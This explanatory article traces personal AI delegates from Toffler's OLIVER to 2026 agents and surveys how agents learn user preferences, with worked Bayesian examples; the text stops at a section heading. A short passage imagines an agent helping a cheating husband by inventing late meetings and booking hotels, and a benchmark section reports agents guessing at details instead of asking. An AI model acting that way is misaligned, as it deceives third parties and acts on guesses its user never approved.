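# Personal agents that learn their user's values and decide for them

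## What a personal delegate is and where the idea came from

A personal delegate is software that makes decisions for one person, using what it has learned about that person. A calendar program qualifies if it picks between two free evenings using a fair estimate of which friend its owner would rather see, but not if it only shows that the evenings are free. The idea appeared in print in 1968 under the name OLIVER, and it reached a wide public two years later through *Future Shock*, Alvin Toffler's book about people who cannot keep up with the pace of change. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both launched agents of roughly this kind. The difficulty has hardly changed since 1968: the software has to work out what someone wants from what they say and do, then act on it while they are busy elsewhere.

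### Toffler's OLIVER

In chapter 19, "Taming Technology", Toffler presents OLIVER (On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder) as an aid for "decision overload". He argues that advanced technology produces "overchoice", which means more goods, services and styles of life than people can sensibly choose between. A machine that made some of those choices for them seemed to offer relief.

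At its simplest, this OLIVER is a personal computer that stores facts such as which friends drink Manhattans and which drink martinis, traffic routes, and stock prices. It also renews magazine subscriptions, pays the rent on time, and orders razor blades. It can remind its owner of his wife's birthday or order the flowers itself. Toffler mentions both options in one sentence, but the difference matters here because only the reminder leaves the choice of present to the owner.

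A connected OLIVER would draw on data held by libraries, hospitals, shops, banks and government agencies to answer almost any question its owner asked. It would have no authority to decide for him, but "some computer scientists" had in mind a version that would. This OLIVER would analyse its owner's words and choices, deduce his system of values, update itself as those values changed, and eventually take "larger and larger decisions for him". It could predict whether he would vote for candidate X, give to charity Y or accept a dinner invitation from Z. It could also predict his reaction to proposals at a committee meeting, which led Toffler to imagine meetings attended by a group of OLIVERs without their owners.

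Toffler discusses OLIVER in the same chapter as supersonic transport and nuclear energy, as a technology that a society should deliberately choose or refuse. He raises the political questions of on what terms people would want a world full of OLIVERs and who should have access to them. He says that deducing a value system is theoretically possible but offers no method for doing it, and he does not consider what happens when an OLIVER deduces the wrong one.

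### The modest original

Toffler's notes cite one source for OLIVER, the April 1968 paper *The Computer as a Communication Device* by J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor. Licklider was a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Taylor ran the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They argued that people would soon communicate better through linked computers than face to face. They described OLIVER in three short paragraphs near the end, where they credited the concept to Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine learning, and chose the acronym in his honor.

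Their OLIVER is a set of programs and data in the network that "acts on behalf of its principal". At its owner's command, it would take notes, or stop taking them, on what he does, what he reads, what he buys and where he buys it. It would record which people are his friends and which are only acquaintances, as well as his employer's rules on proprietary information and the government's rules on classified material. Some parts of the program would be the same for everybody, some would be custom-made, and some would develop quirks through "learning" (the quotation marks are theirs) from experience in one person's service.

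Licklider and Taylor say an OLIVER will know its owner's "value structure", the phrase that matters most for the later history. They follow it immediately with who is prestigious in the owner's eyes, for whom he will do what and with what priority, and who may open which of his files. That reads more like what a good receptionist knows than like a philosophy of life, which fits an OLIVER's job of taking care of "many minor matters" and buffering its owner from a demanding world. They expect readers to object that they are describing a secretary, and reply that secretaries will have OLIVERs too. They also foresee investment guidance and tax advice, but these come from separate network services to which the owner subscribes, not from the OLIVER itself.

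So the source that Toffler cites contains nothing about the larger decisions, or about deducing values from speech or following them as they change. Toffler may have got these ideas from conversations with researchers. After describing meetings of OLIVERs, Toffler adds that experimenters had already held some computer-mediated conferences "of this type". Licklider and Taylor do report a conference held through a computer, organised by Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, but people attended it themselves instead of sending software. They sat at tables set in a square around six television monitors, steered a shared pointer with mice, and got through a week's business in two days.

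No one seems to have built an OLIVER. Licklider and Taylor describe what one "is, or will be when there is one", and the network it was meant to run on did not exist either, since ARPA was still planning to connect 14 computers. Selfridge appears to have left no account of it. In its obituary of him, MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008), called OLIVER one of the clearest early descriptions of a computerised personal assistant, but it treated his 1958 paper "Pandemonium", about small components called demons that recognise patterns together, as the landmark. In a 2006 conversation that Husbands published as *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, Selfridge also singled out Pandemonium as special to him, and OLIVER never came up. He did complain that artificial intelligence had neglected learning and purpose. "You want the software to care", he told Husbands, and by his account nobody yet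 knew how to make it do so.

### From OLIVER to the agents of 2026

The idea of a machine that gets to know one person came up repeatedly. In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), Nicholas Negroponte, an architect at MIT, imagined a design computer that would learn an architect's ways over time. In *Being Digital* (1995), his model for a good interface was a well-trained English butler. Apple made a film in 1987 about the Knowledge Navigator, an imaginary tablet computer with an agent called Phil that did research and managed a calendar. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes the film in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*. He also quotes a 1984 interview in which Steve Jobs said the next computers would behave as if a little person inside the box had begun to anticipate what the user wanted. Jobs expected this to mature in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

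Software agents became a research field in the 1990s, and early examples included programs from Pattie Maes's group at MIT that learned by watching a user deal with mail. People soon used the word "agent" for more than the programs had achieved. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, a 1996 paper by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, opens with a conversation they said they kept having, in which a colleague hears about autonomous agents and remarks that they sound just like computer programs. A personal delegate differs from an ordinary program because it replaces its user's judgement. Deciding whether to renew a lease, for example, requires judgement that paying the rent on the first of the month does not.

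Language models made it possible to build such agents. On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) lists tasks ranging from sending an email or booking travel to setting up a business. According to Meta, Muse can also fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Three weeks later OpenAI announced agents called dots, which have their own cloud computers and carry on between conversations. They ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). While Licklider and Taylor had used a secretary as their comparison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the launch audience that people could delegate to a dot as they would to "a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal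 agent*).

These products handle the chores and question-answering in Toffler's description well, but it is harder to find evidence that they deduce their owner's value system. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised everyone an agent that understands "you, your goals, and everything you care about", and Meta's *Introducing Muse* says the agent learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the person, but these are the company's descriptions of its own product. There is clearer evidence of how much authority the agents have. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places Muse, dots and two similar agents, Grok Bot and Cue, on a four-stage scale that runs from the user taking part in every decision to the agent running a whole area of the user's life, which the user audits afterwards. It puts the current products in the middle, where the larger decisions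 still go back to the owner. They are moving from a stage where the user steers the key decisions to one where the agent makes the routine ones and stops at a few checkpoints.

### The vocabulary, in one dinner invitation

An example based on Toffler's invitation from Z can help define the terms. Nora, who runs a small laboratory, has an agent that handles her messages. On Monday an old friend, Zoe, invites her to dinner on Thursday. Nora has a grant application due at noon on Friday.

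Nora is the *principal*, the person the delegate acts for. "User" means the same thing here. "Principal" comes from law, and so does "proxy", a word for the other party. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (1998) records that engineers borrowed "proxy" from lawyers, who used it for someone with the power to act on another's behalf.

A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. Nora would rather eat at Zoe's than spend the evening at her desk. Her *values* are the lasting concerns that explain many such rankings, such as keeping her old friends and doing her work properly. She can also use her values to criticise her preferences. If she notices that she has chosen her desk on every free evening since March, she can wish she hadn't, and that wish makes sense only because she cares about something her choices haven't served.

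A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. A ranking isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because the right choice can depend on how strong the preferences are. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a train strike that would leave Nora stranded across town at midnight if she went to dinner. If dinner with a train home has a utility of 10, staying at her desk 6 and being stranded 0, accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so she should go. If staying at her desk had a utility of 8 instead, she should stay, even though her ranking of the three outcomes would be the same. A delegate that has learned only her ranking can't tell which she should choose, and most decisions worth delegating carry some risk of this sort.

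Selfridge distrusted this approach. Speaking to Husbands about neural networks and genetic algorithms, he criticized the emphasis on "a single evaluation function" and called for many purposes, judged at different levels. His objection still allows a utility function for Nora, since one number can combine several concerns, but someone has to decide how much an old friendship counts relative to a grant application. Selfridge also held that people's purposes change all the time.

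Finally, the *user model* is the agent's stored estimate of what Nora knows, wants and usually does. It might record that she accepts dinner invitations from old friends, that she cancels four in ten of them at about five in the afternoon, and that she believes Zoe lives an hour away. Zoe moved in the spring and now lives twenty minutes away. Wu and colleagues split the model in two. One part holds fairly stable traits such as values, style of deciding and appetite for risk, and the other holds facts and experience particular to the user. The split is useful because either part can be wrong on its own. For example, an agent that has Nora's values right but her friend's address wrong will still make the wrong decision about Thursday.

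### What the delegate is supposed to be aiming at

Toffler quotes an unnamed enthusiast, a psychologist with computer training, on how closely an OLIVER would resemble its owner. The psychologist says that an impolite boor's OLIVER would act accordingly, and adds, "If you are a marital cheater, OLIVER will know and help."

This is more or less a joke, but it raises a design decision about what the software should aim to do. Suppose the man's records show two years of hotel bookings and invented late meetings. Software that aims to do *what the user would do* books the hotel and invents the meeting, though he may never have asked for either. If he uses OLIVER in the simple way Toffler first describes, he has asked for help with his wife's birthday. Software that aims to do *what the user asks* then sends the flowers and doesn't book the hotel. Software that aims at *what the user would endorse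 on reflection* has to estimate what he would decide if he thought the matter through. He might want to end the affair, end the marriage, or continue both. None of these aims protects the wife's interests. Her claim on how the software behaves is separate from whether it has interpreted her husband correctly.

The aims conflict in Nora's case even though nobody is behaving badly. On Monday morning, before Zoe's message arrived, Nora told her agent to decline every invitation until the application was in. Zoe's message mentions that she is moving to Lisbon on Saturday. If the agent does what Nora asked, it declines. If it does what Nora would do, judging by the habit in its records, it may well send a warm acceptance and then an apology at five on Thursday. If Nora had all the facts, including the Lisbon move and the twenty-minute journey, she would finish the application on Wednesday night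 and go. The agent could ask her, but that would take up the attention OLIVER was supposed to save.

Designers do not always keep the aims separate. Wu and colleagues write that an agent must "make decisions as the user would", and they express this mathematically in an optional appendix. Let x be a situation, o what the user did in it, I the stored user model, and π(o | x, I) the probability that the agent's decision rule gives to that action. They choose the rule and the model to maximise the average of log π(o | x, I) over the user's behaviour, subject to a limit on how inconsistent the agent may be from one context to another. For Nora's dinners, a rule that gives probability p to cancelling has an average score of 0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.4. The agent draws its actions from those same probabilities, so it will cancel on her friends four times in ten, as she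 does. The score doesn't account for her regret about cancelling, and the consistency limit doesn't help, because a steady habit of cancelling is consistent. Yet Wu and colleagues also want progress judged by whether users get outcomes "they endorse", which the formula does not measure.

There are decent arguments for each aim. Doing what the user would do is the easiest to check, because the user eventually acts and the prediction can be compared with what they did. It also suits the committee meeting, where colleagues want to hear the position the absent member would have taken. But it copies errors along with tastes. An agent that imitated Nora faithfully would cancel because of an hour's journey that no longer exists. Doing what the user asks leaves authority and blame with the user, where most people would want them, but instructions can't cover every case. Nora gave hers before she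 had heard of Lisbon, and she could not have listed every exception in advance. Acting on what she would endorse deals with both problems, though it lets software overrule what she said based on a guess about what she would say after more thought. Nobody can observe that reflection directly, so an agent with a bad model of her may sound as sure as one with a good model.

The choice of aim hardly matters for rent, because the tenant would pay it anyway, has asked for it to be paid on time, and would on reflection be glad that it was. Magazine subscriptions are less clear, since many people keep renewing ones they stopped reading years ago. Conflict between the aims tends to become more likely as decisions get bigger. Licklider and Taylor could ignore the problem because their OLIVER handled minor matters, but Toffler's OLIVER was meant to make larger and larger decisions, so it needs a solution.

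### The work that the description implies

Taken apart, Toffler's few sentences give the software a good deal to do:

1. Collect evidence about the owner, from what he says and from what he chooses.
2. Work out which values would explain that evidence.
3. Predict his response to something new, such as a motion in committee or an invitation from Z, well enough that he would recognise it as his own.
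4. Take decisions for him, small ones and then larger ones, which calls for some rule about when to act and when to ask.
5. Stand in for him with other people, and with the software that stands in for them.
6. Revise the estimate as his values change.
7. Notice when the estimate was wrong, and put right whatever followed from it. Toffler leaves this one out, but an OLIVER that can deduce a value system can deduce the wrong one.

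## Gathering evidence about the user: questions, observation and memory

By the time Zoe's invitation arrived, Nora's agent had several kinds of evidence about her. It had the instruction she had typed that morning, a calendar full of dinners she had accepted and cancelled, and an inbox from which it could infer who Zoe is. It could also have asked her. A new agent would have had to rely mostly on what people who run laboratories tend to do, which is a poor guide to what Nora would do.

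Economists call what people say they want their *stated preferences*, and what their choices suggest they want their *revealed preferences*. Researchers who build agents make nearly the same distinction between explicit and implicit preferences. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues, notes that explicit preferences are often highly informative but sparse. Agents therefore infer a great deal from behaviour. For example, an agent might learn a user's dining preferences from years of dinners in their calendar, since few people would write out detailed instructions about dinner.

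| Source | What it reveals | What it costs the user | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Goals and limits, even for situations that have never come up | Time, and the effort of finding words | People leave out what they take for granted or can't describe |
| Interviews | Reasons, plans and circumstances that appear in no record | Attention, each time | People answer even when they have no settled view |
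| Observed choices | What someone picks when something is at stake | Little, if the agent watches ordinary life | A choice mixes preference with habit, error and whatever was on offer |
| Records such as email | Routines, relationships and facts | Privacy, including other people's | They go out of date and omit what is special about today |
| Guesses from similar people | A starting point for a stranger | Nothing at first | They fail for anyone unlike the group |

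### Starting from strangers

The computer scientist Elaine Rich built a program called Grundy that recommended novels to people by forming a quick impression of them, as a librarian does with a stranger. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, gave two reasons for not just asking readers about themselves. It would take too many questions, and the answers would be unreliable, since some people don't know the answer and others would rather not give it. She cited experiments suggesting that people are very bad at reporting on their own thinking. She also cited evidence that people describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from the group they are in, so the same person may give different answers in different company.

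Grundy therefore asked users for a few words describing themselves and inferred the rest. A word could trigger one or more *stereotypes*, which were bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Each trait had a value, usually between −5 and 5, and a confidence rating out of 1,000. For example, the sports-person stereotype gave liking for thrills a value of 5, with a rating of 700, and liking for romance a value of −5, with a rating of 500. When two stereotypes gave different values for a trait on this kind of scale, Grundy averaged the values, weighting each by its rating. Every user started with the ANY-PERSON stereotype, whose middling values had such low ratings that almost any other evidence would displace them.

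In Rich's sample conversation, John Greene describes himself in thirteen words, including "jewish". From that word Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and interested in religious ideas, and it offers him a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He turns it down. Grundy asks whether he objects to the character development, the romance or the politics, and then whether he is uninterested in the relationship of man to God. He says he is, and Grundy corrects that trait. It can trace the mistake because it stores each trait with the grounds for inferring it.

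Rich watched 23 people use the program, which also suggested some books at random at the end of each conversation. Users liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose from their profiles (72 per cent) and 54 of the 114 random ones (47 per cent). Part of the difference may have come from better descriptions, because Grundy used the profiles to pick which features of its chosen books to mention, but described the random books by random features.

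Ten of the users fitted at least one stereotype that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them had that interest. The tenth fitted three such stereotypes (scientist, artist and contemplative) but said he was definitely not interested. Grundy's guess about him was supported by more evidence than its guesses about most of the others, but all of that evidence was about people like him.

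The program could also revise the stereotypes themselves. The one for men started with a strong taste for suspense and fast plots, and that taste weakened with use because the men who tried Grundy tended to be intellectuals. This made the stereotype more accurate about the group, but it did not help a man who differed from the group. Rich also noticed a bias towards early guesses. They counted for more than later ones, though no rule favoured them, because they steered the later questions and suggestions.

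### Reading the diary and the phone

*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) described CAP (Calendar APprentice), a calendar manager at Carnegie Mellon University that learned users' scheduling preferences without asking users to describe them. When a user entered a meeting, CAP suggested details such as its length, place and time, and the user accepted each suggestion or typed over it. Either way, the finished entry became an example to learn from. Each night CAP ran a decision-tree learner over recent entries, which repeatedly split past cases by the question that best separated them, such as who was attending. CAP then turned the branches into if-then rules and kept those that did well on past meetings. One rule might be that meetings with a certain student last half an hour and take place in the user's office.

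CAP built up several thousand rules over about five user-years of use. Its suggestions were accurate enough to be useful as defaults, but users still had to check them, and accuracy dropped when a new semester changed people's schedules. Providing the evidence took users almost no extra effort, since they had to enter their meetings anyway. But a rule that a professor's meetings last half an hour doesn't show whether the professor likes them short or has a class straight afterwards.

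*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a log of 3,051 events from a fictional user's phone, including restaurant bookings, payments, messages and workouts, and asked them to carry out 130 vague requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agents could work out some of the missing details from the log, in this case the restaurant. They could get others, such as the time and the size of the party, only by asking the user, who was simulated by a language model. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 per cent of the required operations but got everything right on only 47.7 per cent of the tasks. It satisfied 76 per cent of the criteria that depended on the log and 51 per cent of those that depended on asking.

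More history helped only up to a point. Giving Qwen3.8-27B, one of the smaller models, the 50 most relevant events raised its score on details that the log could settle from 35 to 63 per cent, and the full log added nothing further. But with the full log, the model obtained 21 per cent of the details it needed to ask for, down from 34 per cent. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility of asking, then justified a guess instead. In other failures, the agent did not notice that there was a decision to make. One agent, told to book a round trip with no dates, kept the dates the app had already filled in. A record is good evidence of someone's habits, but it seems to make agents too confident about the new parts of a request.

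### Showing against telling

A diary contains choices the user made for other reasons. An agent could also give the user a few choices designed to reveal what they want, or ask them to write it down. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods with real money at stake.

Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States online. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which were sets of cash prizes with a probability for each prize. Two of the pairs were easy, five were hard, and six tested for a well-known inconsistency. People then spent at least a minute writing a prompt to tell an AI agent how to choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then made 13 similar choices, without knowing that these would be used to check the agents' predictions. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5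 the person's first 13 choices and another copy the person's prompt, and had both predict the new choices. Either agent's picks could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write good prompts. The analysis covered 267 people, after excluding those who had pasted text into their prompts or written nothing informative.

The agent given the choices matched 74 per cent of the new ones, and the agent given the prompt matched 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a choice in 13. It looks larger against the 65 per cent that the model matched with no information about the person, since the choices added nine points and the prompt six. A standard economic model of risk aversion, which Ellis and Huang fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75 per cent, so the language model predicted about as well as the standard method from the same data.

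The agent didn't need all 13 choices either. It matched the prompt with two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs that tested for inconsistency. Two choices from the easy pairs brought it only to 68 per cent, presumably because nearly everyone answers those pairs the same way. To learn quickly, an agent should therefore ask about cases on which people differ.

The prompts seem to have fallen short because of how people wrote them. When Claude followed the same instructions and described each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using that description matched 73 per cent. A written description could therefore contain nearly all the information in the choices, but most people's did not. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's. They used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and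 "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction to go for the highest chance of winning is enough for an easy pair, but it is little use when the likelier prize is also the smaller one and the person would sometimes take the gamble. Writing skill mattered for models too, since descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got only 71 per cent.

Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and the prompt for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Prompts did particularly badly for people who showed the inconsistency, which takes its name from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose the prizes are $30 and $40:

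- Option A is $30 for certain, and option B is an 80 per cent chance of $40.
- Option C is a 25 per cent chance of $30, and option D is a 20 per cent chance of $40.

C and D are A and B with every chance of winning divided by four. Let u be a person's utility function, with u($0) = 0. Someone who maximises average utility prefers A to B when u($30) > 0.8 × u($40). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40), which is the condition for preferring C to D. So anyone who takes A should also take C, but many people take A and D, as if certainty had extra value.

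The first 13 choices could reveal up to four reversals of this kind, in either direction. The two agents did about equally well among people who showed none. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 2.6 points for the agent with the choices and 4.1 points for the agent with the prompt. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals may have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to articulate. Someone who follows the rule needs to describe only how cautious they are, while someone who puts extra value on certainty must also describe that tendency, which they may never have noticed.

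People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When each chose one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one (leaving out ties), which is statistically no better than chance. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, but those expectations were often wrong. Users would face the same judgement if a settings page let them choose between "learn from what I do" and "follow what I write".

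Most real agents will have both kinds of evidence, and the two will sometimes conflict. In the experiment, when the choices and the prompt pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think this fits known differences in how the companies train their models. A user who switches models may unknowingly change how much weight the agent gives their own words.

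Lotteries suit observation unusually well, so these results don't show that an agent should watch its users and ignore what they write. Lotteries involve only money, they affect nobody else, every option is on the screen with its odds, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Attitudes to risk are also hard to put into words. A user can easily write "I'm vegetarian", while an agent might have to watch many meals to be sure of it. An agent could learn very little from two of Nora's past dinners about how she weighs an old friendship against a grant application.

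The scoring also favours choices as evidence, because the correct answer was whatever people chose next. Any stable quirk therefore counted as something for the agent to learn. If shown their own preference for A and D, some people would defend it and others would want to change it. For the second group, a prompt might come closer to what they would endorse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when temptation distorts what people choose, or a wish to look good distorts what they say, it may be unclear whether the choice or the statement reflects the true preference.

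### When the software asks the questions

In an interview, the user still has to put their preferences into words, but the software chooses the questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced GATE, a framework in which a language model asks people free-form questions to learn their preferences. This was sometimes more accurate than having people write prompts, and took them less effort. However, the tasks were fairly simple, and later tests have been less encouraging.

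By default, models ask users too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning. The simulated users had hidden preferences about how the model should explain its answer, such as how much jargon to use. The models had five turns to ask about these preferences but asked an average of 1.42 questions. In 29 per cent of cases, the model's attempt to personalise its answer suited the user less well than a generic answer. Preferences in this test also depended on the situation. The same person might want technical terms when revising for an exam and plain language in a medical emergency, so an answer the user gave last week may not apply today.

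Prompting models to ask more questions also makes them ask more unnecessary ones. When Ning and colleagues added a stage for questions before each task, the share of details Claude Sonnet 5 obtained that only the user could supply rose from 26 to 85 per cent, and its success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent. But the share of its requests that produced new information it needed fell from 60 to 43 per cent.

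Sometimes a user can't answer a question about their preferences because they haven't formed any yet. Someone buying a first tent may have no view on groundsheets until a shop assistant explains the choice. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents too often treat such people as experts who only need to be asked. They built a shopping test, COSHOP, in which simulated users form some of their preferences only when the agent teaches them something through an explanation or an example. None of the five models they tested scored above 56 per cent after five turns. The models could find suitable items, but their conversations did little to help users learn what they wanted. An agent that decides for its user needs to give this help carefully, because helping someone form a preference can also influence what that preference is.

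*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether an assistant asks about a user's standing rule during one task because it will matter in the next. For example, an assistant booking a single flight might ask whether its user ever wants to leave before eight in the morning. Most earlier tests rewarded only questions that helped with the task at hand.

These tests mostly rely on simulated users, who have an answer ready and don't get bored. With real people, researchers have mainly tested whether an interview helps a model predict someone's later answers. A model that is given data about one person and answers as that person would is called a *digital twin*. The evidence is mixed. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites work in which agents built from two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers better than agents that knew only demographic facts such as age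 and sex, but also a later study in which twins with much fuller profiles were no more accurate than the demographic ones. It argues that interviews elicit traits rather than decision policies. For example, a person can truthfully describe themselves as generous without giving an agent any way to tell which charity appeals they would respond to.

In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), adding interview transcripts generally improved predictions of how consumers would respond to marketing. But AI-moderated interviews had no demonstrated advantage over interviews with fixed questions. That is fairly good news for designers of personal agents, since fixed questions are cheaper to run and easier to inspect. Anthropic chose conversational interviews for Project Deal, its experiment with agents that traded on behalf of its staff.

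### How ChatGPT builds its profile

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. A user could say "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the model would save a line to consult in later chats. The notes went out of date, and some conflicted. Thurrott, a technology news site, quoted OpenAI's example of a user whose notes recorded both that they were training for a marathon and that they had sprained an ankle.

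In April 2025 OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats in the background and writes memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, announced a version that can replace the notepad. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this version writes a prose profile with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel. The system updates the profile over time, so once July has passed, it describes the trip to Singapore as one the user took.

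One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how much such a profile can contain. A user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip and mentions no preferences. The model builds the plan around wildlife and photography. It recommends restaurants with "real tables" because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating", and it describes their need for air conditioning as "unusually strict".

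OpenAI tests the memory system for recall, for following preferences and for staying current. Success at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026, The Decoder reported. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent. The system still fails to follow preferences in nearly three cases out of ten, and the tests cover fairly simple matters, such as whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. They measure whether the model uses what it has stored about the user, not whether its inferences about the user are true.

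Users can see much of this, but not all of it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. A summary page shows the main points of the profile and lets the user correct them, but it may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". Some responses come with a list of the chats, files or emails that contributed, which may also be incomplete. Grundy recorded its reasons for assigning every trait, but it had only 90 stereotypes to keep track of, which is easier than tracking years of conversation.

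The gaps matter most for inferences. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the journalist Amanda Caswell points out that a user can in seconds spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves. A wrong assumption that the system made is much harder to see and can affect every later answer.

Removing information from ChatGPT's memory takes more work than correcting it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but doesn't delete the source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, then remove the information from any other chats, files and connected apps where it appears. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

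## Turning choices into an estimate of values

Nora also flies to conferences. Her agent has watched her book three flights, and each time she paid $100 extra to arrive three hours sooner. These bookings suggest that she values her time highly, but they don't show how highly, or how sure the agent should be. To work out both, the agent needs candidate utility functions, a choice model (an assumption about how a person's values lead to choices) and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

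### Three bookings

Suppose an hour saved is worth either $20 or $60 to Nora. A working system would consider many more values, but two are enough to show the method. Before the first booking, the agent has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are the *prior*.

The simplest choice model assumes Nora always takes the better option. If an hour is worth $20 to her, the fast flight saves her 3 × $20 = $60 of time for $100, so she would never book it. One fast booking, perhaps made because the slow flight left at five in the morning, would then cut the probability of $20 to zero. A slow booking the next month would rule out $60 as well, and the agent would have no candidate values left.

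The *logistic choice model* avoids this by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(fast | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(fast) − U(slow)]))

Here v is the value of an hour in dollars, and P(fast | v) is the probability that Nora books the fast flight if v is her true value. U(fast) and U(slow) are the utilities of the two flights in dollars, so their difference is 3v − 100. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. β is her sensitivity, which measures how strongly her choices respond to each dollar of difference. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she takes the better flight almost every time.

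One justification for the logistic formula is that how much a person values each option varies slightly from one occasion to the next, and they choose whichever they value most at that moment. If this variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logistic formula. *Bayesian active learning for choice models with deep Gaussian processes* (2018), on learning what airline passengers want, uses Gumbel noise for this reason. The more familiar normal distribution leads to a rival formula called probit. *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations* (2016), which describes a route planner that learns from a traveller's comparisons between pairs of routes, uses the logistic formula because it performs about as well as probit and is easier to compute.

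With β = 0.02 per dollar, the calculation for one fast booking runs as follows:

- If v = 20, the difference in utility is 60 − 100 = −40. Multiplying by β gives −0.8, so P(fast | 20) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31.
- If v = 60, the difference is 180 − 100 = 80. Multiplying by β gives 1.6, so P(fast | 60) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.6)) = 0.83.

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability of Nora's choice if that candidate were correct, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. After one fast booking, the $60 value has a probability of (0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.31) = 0.73. That result, the *posterior*, becomes the prior for the next booking.

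| Fast bookings so far | Weight of $20 | Weight of $60 | Probability of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.416 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.346 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.95 |

If Nora then books a slow flight, the agent multiplies by 0.69 and 0.17 instead, and the probability of $60 falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The order of the bookings doesn't affect the result, because the calculation only multiplies numbers.

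The agent can now decide about a flight it has never seen Nora consider. Suppose a faster flight costs $90 more and saves two hours. Before any bookings, the average of the two candidate values is $40 an hour, so two hours are worth $80 and the agent should take the slow flight. After one fast booking, the average is about $49, so two hours are worth $98 and it should take the fast one. The agent still estimates a 27 per cent chance that the lower value is correct, in which case the fast flight would waste $50 of Nora's money.

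The estimate depends heavily on β, which the agent's designer often has to assume. A single fast booking raises the probability of $60 from 0.50 to only 0.53 if β is 0.002, but to 0.9997 if β is 0.2. The calculation also assumes that the logistic formula describes Nora's choices fairly well, and people depart from it in ways that can make the agent confident of the wrong value.

A richer version describes each option by several features, such as price, duration and number of stops, and assigns the person a weight for each. The utility of a flight is the sum of each feature times its weight, and the agent keeps a probability for every combination of weights. With many features there are too many combinations to check one by one, so programs approximate the probabilities. The route planner represents them as a single bell-shaped distribution over the weights, which it can update fast enough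 to make recommendations while the traveller waits. Agents can also learn from users' comments. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent that books flights updates its estimate of the user's weights from what the user says about one set of flights, then uses the estimate to choose from other sets without instructions.

### From one choice to a whole plan

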